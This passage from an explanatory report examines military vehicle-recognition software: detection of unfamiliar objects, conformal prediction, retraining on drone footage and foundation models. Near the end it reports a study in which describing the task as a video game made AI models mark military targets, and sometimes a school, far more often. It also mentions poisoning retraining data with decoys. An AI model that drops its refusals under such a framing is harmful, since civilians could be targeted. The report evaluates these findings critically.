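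average of ℓ over familiar images + λ × average of ℓ_out over outliers, with ℓ_out = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k,

where K is the number of known classes and λ sets how much the outliers count. For an outlier with confidences of 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, ℓ_out is 1.99. It falls to its minimum of 1.10 when each class gets a third.

Outlier exposure can lower the classifier's confidence on the howitzer from 86% to 33% if the outliers include something like a howitzer. Engineers might use tractors, sheds and civilian trucks as outliers. Whether these help with an enemy vehicle nobody has photographed depends on how closely it resembles them, which nobody can check in advance. Outlier exposure has had a much smaller advantage on large photo collections than on small benchmarks.

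### Photographs, noise and radar images of known vehicles

Rainey and colleagues also tested a distance score on radar images that ranged from nearly familiar to absurd. The method has four steps:

1. Run every reference image through the network and scale its features to length 1.
2. For each image, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
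4. Flag a new image if its distance to its k-th nearest reference image is above the threshold.

The reference images were simulated, with heavy random noise added to make the networks less sensitive to small details. The table gives the range over four of the 50 networks, with k = 1.

| Test images | Flagged | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the added noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
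| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, radar at about 14 to 17 degrees | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, radar at about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no correct class |
| Pure random noise | 100% | no correct class |

The detector was perfect on photographs and noise, which are obviously different from radar images of vehicles. On radar images of vehicles, its flags were a poor guide to accuracy. It flagged most of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified very well, and far fewer of the real images, on which they made more errors. At 30 degrees, it flagged 88% of the images for a network that classified 26% correctly, and 96% for a network that classified 81% correctly.

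Flags on individual images were more useful. Among the real images at familiar angles, the four networks were right on 52% to 78% of the flagged images and 76% to 92% of the others. But the least accurate network made 223 of its 417 errors on unflagged images, so an analyst who checked only flagged images would have missed more than half of its errors.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace measuring accuracy, because images can differ from the training data in many ways that don't stop a good network from recognizing the target. The results come from one network design and mostly one detection method, although the researchers mention similar findings with a second method.

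### Unknown vehicles that resemble known ones

A harder test for a detector is a military vehicle missing from training. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) ran this test on thermal images from the US Army archive in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*. They left an ordinary classifier unchanged and added a second network, trained only on the known vehicles. For each class, they calculated how far the second network's output was from its usual value and multiplied that distance by the classifier's confidence. If the highest product was below a threshold, the software reported an unknown object.

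The team tried three divisions of the archive's 11 vehicle types. The AUROC figures are for the same small network design throughout.

| Known types | Unknown types | New method | Three older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types, including the BMP-2 and BTR-70 | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup truck, SUV | 90% | 56%, 76%, 80% |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 79% | 61%, 67%, 53% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 87% | 45%, 53%, 80% |

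When the known types were tracked vehicles, the older methods scored 61%, 67% and 53%. The new method did clearly better, but in about a fifth of comparisons it still ranked a known vehicle as less familiar than an unknown one. That is surprisingly weak, given how different wheels and tracks look, though the images were only 32 pixels square, which may have hidden much of the difference. In the first division, the unknown types included both a T-72 and a pickup truck, and the paper doesn't report them separately, so the 90% could combine excellent detection of pickups with poor detection of T-72s.

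The comparison with older methods needs some caution because, in the same paper's test on ordinary photographs, each older method's accuracy and AUROC have the same digits (78.13% and 0.7813, for example), which looks like a copying error. The new method's accuracy on the vehicles it was trained on was also only 83%, 79% and 70% in the three divisions.

In radar images of ships, how well a score detects an unfamiliar class depends heavily on which class was left out of training. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used six pretrained models and two satellite datasets with three classes: cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They withheld each class in turn and tested whether several scores could detect it. The table gives the highest AUROC any model achieved with each score.

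| Dataset | Missing class | Softmax | Variation under dropout | Distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63% | 52% | 60% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42% | 49% | 66% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43% | 50% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75% | 52% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58% | 52% | 48% |

Softmax scored below 50% in three of the six tests, which means it usually gave unknown ships higher confidence than known ones in those tests. Dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times with some of its units switched off at random. Dropout did no better than guessing, probably because the researchers applied it only to a small classifier on top of a fixed network.

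Distance was the best score overall, but its result for picking out tankers was 88% in one dataset and 48% in the other. The satellites have very different resolutions, about 1.5 metres and 20 metres, so a ship that is distinctive in one dataset may be too blurred to distinguish in the other. These figures also somewhat overstate what an army could expect, since it would have to choose one of the six models before the unknown ship appeared.

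High accuracy on known classes did not mean that a model could detect unfamiliar ones either. With cargo ships missing from FUSARShip, the most accurate model classified 97% of the known ships correctly, but no distance score exceeded 60%. Within the known classes, distance hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Distance can help to find a new kind of ship without helping to find a tanker misclassified as a cargo ship.

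Other researchers are more optimistic. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, report reliable detection of unknown objects in satellite photographs of the sea, and argue that this tells an operator whether to trust the software. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reports robust detection on MSTAR. Both may be right about the unknown objects they tested, but one set of unknowns can't support a general claim. In the ship results, changing the missing class moved the same score from excellent to useless.

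A known type of vehicle can also be unfamiliar if it is seen from an angle missing from the training images, as in Shaya's partial-library test. It remains unknown whether any of these scores would have given a warning in that test.

### The analyst's workload

Unfamiliar vehicles are usually rare, so even a good detector takes up a lot of analysts' time with false alarms. Suppose the software processes 10,000 familiar objects and 100 unfamiliar ones, catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 30% of the familiar ones. It raises 3,000 + 95 = 3,095 flags, and 95 of them are correct. The table assumes an analyst needs ten seconds per flag.

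| Familiar objects wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share that are right | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,095 | 3% | 8.6 hours |
| 10% | 1,095 | 9% | 3 hours |
| 1% | 195 | 49% | 33 minutes |

Many detectors have false-alarm rates above 30%. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested four scores on photographs, with thresholds set to reject 95% of unknown objects. The false-alarm rates were between 85% and 95% with a standard network, ResNet-50, and between 38% and 52% with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Changing the network affected these rates much more than changing the score. Even a 38% rate would mean wrongly flagging 3,800 of every 10,000 known objects.

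Some of those flags would still help an analyst correct errors. In the radar experiment by Rainey and colleagues, every vehicle was of a known type, but between 22% and 48% of the flagged real images had a wrong label.

An analyst with only an hour could sort the images by score and check the top 360. The number of unfamiliar vehicles among them depends on the very top of the ranking. The AUROC doesn't measure this, because it gives equal weight to every pair of images, including images the analyst won't have time to check.

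### Vehicles that never get a score

All of these scores can be computed only for objects the detector has detected. If it misses a turtle tank because the tank looks like a shed, there is no confidence, energy or distance score to compare with a threshold.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 don't count unknown objects that a detector misses, so published scores can hide these failures. It proposes measures that do count them, in which an unknown object is found only if the software labels it unknown and draws a box that overlaps it by more than half.

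The share of unfamiliar vehicles that reach the analyst is

P(flagged) = P(detected) × P(flagged | detected)

If the detector finds 60 of 100 unfamiliar vehicles and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score flags 95% of those 60, the analyst receives 57 of the 100. A paper that measured only the detected vehicles would report that the score flagged 95% of unfamiliar vehicles.

Estimates of an object's position have the same gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a drone detector that estimates the uncertainty in each bounding box's position. This estimate distinguished badly placed boxes from good ones with an AUROC of 75% in colour images but only 56% in infrared. The difference between colour and infrared was much the same for large and small targets. The test excluded frames where the detector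 found nothing.

A lower detection threshold can reveal vehicles the detector missed. Otherwise, finding them requires a source outside the detector, such as a person who watches part of the raw video, a second sensor or a later report from troops on the ground.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of classes, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. For a guarantee of 90%, it works like this:

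1. Take n labelled images that the network has not trained on.
2. For each one, calculate s = 1 − the confidence in its true class.
3. Sort the values and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new image, list every class whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

With 99 images, q is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.70, the list includes every class with at least 30% confidence. The caged tank, with confidences of 45% for T-72, 38% for T-62, 12% for BMP-2 and 5% for truck, would then get the list "T-72 or T-62".

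The guarantee requires the old images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's value of s is then equally likely to rank in any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network produces longer lists.

The 90% is an average. If 90% of the images show trucks and 10% show tanks, the lists could include the right class for 95% of the trucks and only 45% of the tanks, and the guarantee would still hold.

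A shift breaks the assumption. If snow lowers confidence in the true class below 30% in four images out of ten, the lists contain the right class only 60% of the time, although the software still presents them as 90% lists. Statisticians have a weighted version of the method, but like reweighting training images, it can't account for kinds of images missing from the calibration data.

If the vehicle's type isn't among the known classes, the list can't contain the right name. A long list might still make an analyst suspicious, but the howitzer that scored 86% for "tank" would get a list with "tank" as its only entry.

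### Why no score can catch everything

If engineers knew how both familiar and unfamiliar images were distributed, the best possible score would be the ratio

u(x) = p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

Training images can be used to estimate how likely an image is among familiar inputs, but not among unfamiliar ones, which depend on what the enemy builds next year. Every out-of-distribution (OOD) detector therefore relies on a guess about unfamiliar images. A distance score in effect assumes that they are spread widely through the feature space, and outlier exposure assumes that they resemble the outliers chosen for training.

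In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs nearly as well as possible without some restriction on what those inputs may be. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. If a new tank and a T-72 produce the same blurred image at 3 kilometres, any score computed from the image will be the same for both. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. Anyone who claims that a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs therefore has to state which inputs the claim covers.

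An army can still make good use of these scores by testing them on cases it can stage. It can withhold known vehicle types from training one at a time, add nets and cages to others, and measure how many of these vehicles each score places near the top of the analyst's queue. It can also combine a distance score with a monitor of image quality, like the one Becker and colleagues tested in bad weather, since a new vehicle on a clear day and a known one in fog may trigger different warnings. A high score is a good reason to check an image sooner when conditions match those tests, but a low score in untested conditions is no evidence that the software's answer is right.

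## Retraining on battlefield footage and using larger models

Engineers can't foresee a turtle tank, but they can retrain their software once drones have filmed a few. Retraining is the best reply to the charge that recognition software is brittle. Peacetime images are scarce and don't resemble combat, but a war produces new images every day, of the actual enemy and from the sensors the drones use. The side with the software may also adapt faster, because it can copy an improved network to thousands of drones overnight while the enemy has to alter vehicles one at a time. If repainting a truck takes four hours, repainting 5,000 takes 20,000 hours of labor.

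Project Maven's first deployment, in 2017, supports this reply. According to a Defense One report that UAS Vision republished, the team trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, then deployed them to a part of the region with different surroundings. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, mentioned more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. A few days into the trials, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the deployment, after several updates, the figure was about 80%.

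Halving the error rate that quickly is impressive, but Shanahan was describing his own project, and the report doesn't say which images the team used to measure accuracy. A small drone often films the same area day after day, so the software may have improved partly by learning particular buildings, which wouldn't help it in another province.

### From a drone's video to an updated network

An update has six steps:

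1. Collect the video. An attack drone destroys its own camera, so only what it transmitted survives.
2. Select the frames worth labelling.
3. Label the objects in them.
4. Train the network.
5. Test it.
6. Install it on the drones.

Maven's team refined its algorithm six times in about eight days, but it was correcting an existing network at one location. Liu and colleagues, who were building the ATRNet-STAR dataset from nothing, needed months to collect and label its radar images.

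The choice of which frames to label matters because nobody can label them all. At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames. Keeping one frame per second leaves 1.8 billion. At ten seconds per frame, labelling them would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. Keeping one frame per minute would reduce that to about 42 people working for a year.

Software can speed up labelling by drawing boxes for people to correct. Shanahan described analysts correcting Maven when it misidentified an object. Analysts can easily fix a wrong label, but they may not notice a tank that has no box. In training, any part of a frame without a box usually counts as background, so an unlabelled tank under a net trains the network to ignore tanks under nets.

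Training models near the front could reduce the time spent moving video. Defense Daily's *NGA, Army Unit Test AI-Based System For Locating And Identifying Objects* describes a prototype that trains models in the field on images from small drones and sends detections to soldiers' portable devices, even without a network connection. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, tested it with the 18th Airborne Corps.

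### Ukraine's footage and who can train on it

Ukraine probably has the best supply of such footage. Its unmanned systems along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. In 2026 the ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where defence companies can train and test models on data that closely resembles real conditions. Manufacturers can also test new equipment at a site called the Iron Range, which ran more than 550 tests in its first year.

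In June 2026 TechRadar reported that a US company, Enabled Intelligence, would also train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

The ministry's best-known performance claims concern Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches drone video for Russian equipment. In 2025 the ministry said that Avengers could identify about 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams and detect an individual object in 2.2 seconds. Both figures come from an interested party. Fast detection is useful, since a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 37 metres in 2.2 seconds, but the detection time doesn't show how often the software mistakes other objects for equipment.

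The 70% is closer to a measure of accuracy, but it leaves out false alarms and perhaps hidden tanks that nobody noticed in the video. Aero Center's estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets could therefore be compatible with the ministry's figure.

### What combat footage leaves out

Combat footage contains mostly targets that somebody found. If p(x) is the probability that a vehicle has appearance x, and s(x) is the chance that drone crews find and record such a vehicle, then

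p_footage(x) ∝ p(x) × s(x)

Suppose an area has 100 tanks in the open and 100 under nets, and crews find 80 of the open tanks and 20 of the netted ones. Software that detects 90% of open tanks and 30% of netted ones would find 72 + 6 = 78 of the 100 tanks in the footage, but only 90 + 30 = 120 of all 200, or 60%. Even 60% is optimistic, because the 80 netted tanks the crews missed were probably better hidden than the 20 they found.

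Engineers can correct for this by weighting each example by 1/s(x). Each open tank then counts as 1.25 and each netted one as 5, which brings the measured detection rate back to 60%. But they have to know s(x), which requires counting the tanks the crews missed. An army could estimate s(x) by hiding captured vehicles under nets and sending its own drone crews to look for them.

Half a million hours of footage from one war also cover a limited range of places. Training on Ukrainian fields and villages won't prepare a network for a tropical forest, just as work in the desert didn't prepare Maven for the Philippines. Footage collected from May onward will also include little snow until winter.

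Ukrainian attack drones film mostly Russian vehicles. If nearly every T-72 in their footage has the label "enemy", a network may learn to call any T-72 an enemy tank, although Ukraine uses T-72s too. Developers could fix this by filming Ukrainian vehicles with the same drones.

An enemy can also corrupt the data used for retraining. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, lists data poisoning among the ways adversaries will exploit military AI. Russian troops could do this by putting out convincing decoys, without hacking a server. If an automatic labelling tool labels the decoys as tanks, the next version of the software will learn to attack decoys.

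### Forgetting old conditions

Training a network on new footage can damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in simple networks in 1989.

A network with only one weight, w, shows how retraining can undo earlier learning. Suppose its loss is (w − 1)² on summer images and (w − 3)² on winter images. After summer training, w is 1 and the summer loss is zero. If engineers then train only on winter images, w moves to 3 and the summer loss rises to 4, because the winter loss doesn't include errors on summer images. Training on both seasons equally gives w = 2 and a loss of 1 on each. A real network has millions of weights and can usually fit both seasons much better, but retraining must still include some way to preserve what it learned from summer images.

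Engineers usually reduce forgetting by mixing old images into every round of training, which requires them to keep those images. They can also leave most of the network's weights fixed, or add a penalty for moving the weights far from their old values. These last two methods also limit how much the network can learn from the new footage.

Retraining can raise a network's average score even as it forgets how to recognize targets in some conditions. Suppose that, on a set of 1,000 test images, an updated network corrects 60 of the old network's errors but gets 40 images wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. But suppose all 40 new errors are among the 50 images with snow, and the old network got 45 of those 50 right. Accuracy in snow has then fallen from 90% to about 10%. Engineers therefore need to test each update separately on old conditions, as well as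 on new vehicles absent from its training footage.

Running a stored test set takes minutes or hours, so developers have little excuse for skipping it. Capacity for field trials is more limited. If ten companies each brought one update a week to the Iron Range, they would need 520 tests a year, nearly as many as the site ran in total in its first year.

### The race between disguises and updates

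Suppose the enemy changes the look of its vehicles every T days, and an update takes L days from the change to installation. If L is shorter than T, the network is out of date for the first L days of each period, so

share of time out of date = L/T

If the vehicles have changed again by the time each update arrives, the network is always out of date.

In an invented example, Russian crews change their paint every 60 days. The developers need 20 days to respond:

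| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Notice that the software is missing trucks | 7 |
| Collect and select footage | 5 |
| Label it | 3 |
| Train | 1 |
| Test | 2 |
| Install | 2 |

If the Russians change the paint on their trucks every 60 days, and it takes L = 20 days to notice the change and update the network, the network is out of date a third of the time. If it detects 80% of trucks when up to date and 40% when not, its average is 80 × 2/3 + 40 × 1/3, or about 67%. Doubling the speed of training saves only half a day. Noticing the change in two days instead of seven cuts L to 15 days and raises the average to 70%. If the paint changes every 15 days and L is still 20, the network is never up to date and detection stays at 40%.

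It takes time to notice that the system is missing trucks, because no error appears on the screen. Collecting images can also take longer than five days when a disguise is rare. If drones record 100 usable images of striped trucks a day and the developers want 3,000, they have to wait a month. Synthetic images could shorten that wait.

The model is too pessimistic in treating every disguise as completely new, because a network trained on ten paint patterns may handle the eleventh without an update. It also assumes that all the vehicles change on the same day, whereas painting a fleet takes weeks.

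The 67% average is too optimistic because an enemy can save a new disguise for an offensive. The 20 bad days would then come when a brigade under attack most needs accurate recognition.

Developers could measure how quickly a network goes out of date by keeping each month's version and testing it on footage from the following months. If the June version scores 80% on June footage, 70% on July footage and 50% on August footage, they know roughly how often they need to update. To separate the effects of changes in the vehicles from those of changes in the season, they could include footage of a few unmodified vehicles from every month.

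### Larger models and searches by description

Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to a task. Their main advantage for an army is that they need fewer new images, as TNO's results with eight photographs per vehicle type suggest. Starting from a good one could therefore shorten the retraining loop considerably.

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. Hofmeijer and colleagues write that even large foundation models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields. SARATR-X, pretrained on radar images, still used the background to classify vehicles.

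Open-vocabulary detectors offer a faster kind of update. The operator types a description, and the software draws boxes around objects that match it. One network turns each region of the image into a list of numbers, v, and another turns the description into a list of the same length, t. The match between them is

similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Say a turtle tank scores 0.22 for "tank" and 0.29 for "shed". The software calls it a shed. The operator adds "tank covered by a metal shed", which scores 0.31, and the tank now gets the right name. That update took seconds and no new images.

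It works only if pretraining has linked such words to images of that kind. Most of these models learned from captioned colour photographs, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the links may suit thermal images poorly. The same limit applies to methods that prepare a network for fog without foggy images, by using descriptions such as "in fog" to alter its features during training.

Ready-made models can also fail on objects that look familiar. Scale AI's *Machine Perception for Human Protection* (2025) describes a year of work with the US Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, on software to monitor the waters around a base. Existing open-source models produced more false alarms than useful alerts. In one clip, a standard detector found a boat but missed a jet ski. None of the models could reliably tell authorised military vessels from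 other craft, so the team collected and labelled new images. Scale AI sells labelled data, so it has an interest in finding that existing models fall short. The models are also now old.

General vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well they could work out where 6,000 photographs were taken. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best human players of a similar guessing game that used different images. Results were similar for photographs newer than the models' training data, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

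These were ordinary photographs that people had posted online. Recognising Cape Town from a pub sign is a very different task from distinguishing a T-72 from a T-62 in a thermal image at 3 kilometres.

Large models are also hard to run on a drone. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 100 gigabytes of memory just to hold them, more than any module in Nvidia's Jetson Orin series has. A drone could send its video to a distant computer instead, but that adds delay and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

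### What the Vals AI study measured

The newest test of these models on military images is *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) by Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. Vals AI built a 3D battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians and ambulances. It generated drone images from almost 200 viewpoints and asked 14 models to draw boxes around military targets. In another test, the models marked targets in real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian city where an American missile hit a school in February 2026.

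The study was meant to find out whether the models would take part at all, and Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. Press reports described the results as recognition errors. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the study assessed image recognition and not competence in real operations.

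According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, the main score was the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target. A model that correctly marked one tank would score the same as one that marked a tank and 14 civilians.

Many of the models' answers depended on whether the researchers said the images came from a video game. The first three rows of the table give the share of drone-image responses with at least one target. Two of those rows come from Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) and the other from IBTimes UK. The last two rows, from Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, give the share of satellite-image responses that marked the school.

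| Test and model | Plain request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images, GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Drone images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Drone images, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 75% |
| Minab school, Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Minab school, three OpenAI models | 0% | 28%, 41% and 34% |

GPT-6 Astra's figure for tanks rose from 6% to 92% when the researchers mentioned a game. Its weights were the same, so the increase reflects greater willingness to answer rather than better recognition. The OpenAI models' 0% for the school doesn't show good recognition either, because they mostly refused plain requests or returned empty lists, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026).

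Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school about as often with a plain request (22 of 32 trials) as with the game (23 of 32), so the game does not explain the result. The model may have mistaken the school for part of the neighbouring military complex, which would be a failure of recognition, or it may have recognised the school and marked it anyway, which would be a failure of judgement. Researchers could tell which happened by asking the model what each building is before asking which ones are military.

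The study therefore gives strong evidence that the models are sensitive to the prompt and some evidence that their recognition or judgement is poor, but it does not estimate their accuracy. Vals AI could estimate accuracy on the drone images with little extra work. Its researchers placed every object in the 3D scene, so they could count how many tanks each model found and how many civilians it marked by mistake.

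For an army that relies on a commercial model, differences between versions are just as worrying, because a supplier's update can drastically change a system's output even when nothing about the enemy has changed. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

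Vals AI itself doubts that general models will soon pick targets aboard drones, because they respond slowly and drones have limited computing power. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, the company thinks developers are more likely in the near term to have the models label combat video in bulk, then train small detectors on the labels. This would remove much of the labour from retraining. The detectors would also learn the models' errors. If a model drew target boxes around ambulances, a detector trained on those boxes would learn to look for ambulances.

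### Vehicles in the open and hidden vehicles

The most favourable reports from the front concern trucks on roads. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every video Ukrainian units release of long-range drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles. Because the units choose which videos to release, the footage shows that the technology can work but not how often it does. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drones that compare the camera's image with stored examples and steer towards the object. Another expert in the article expects operators to remain necessary, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

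Anthropic's simulated drone tests show how much harder a hidden vehicle can be to hit. Language models wrote software to steer a drone into a vehicle already marked with a box in the first frame, so the software had to follow the target but did not have to recognise it. After each launch, the model received the camera footage and flight data and could revise its code.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a brightly coloured parked car in 80% of launches. Its hit rate fell to 47% when the vehicle moved at road speed, and to 8% when the vehicle was similar in colour to its surroundings. No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to evade the drone. Quick feedback, the main strength of the retraining loop, was not enough by itself. However, each model had only 12 launches per attempt to improve its code, so a longer effort might do better.

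Driverless cars are the most encouraging precedent for retraining on battlefield footage. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that Waymo collected millions of miles of driving data, trained its cars on them and tested the cars rigorously under human supervision. Even so, the cars drive only in limited, carefully mapped areas. Armies face a harder problem because their enemies disguise themselves to fool cameras, which pedestrians don't do.
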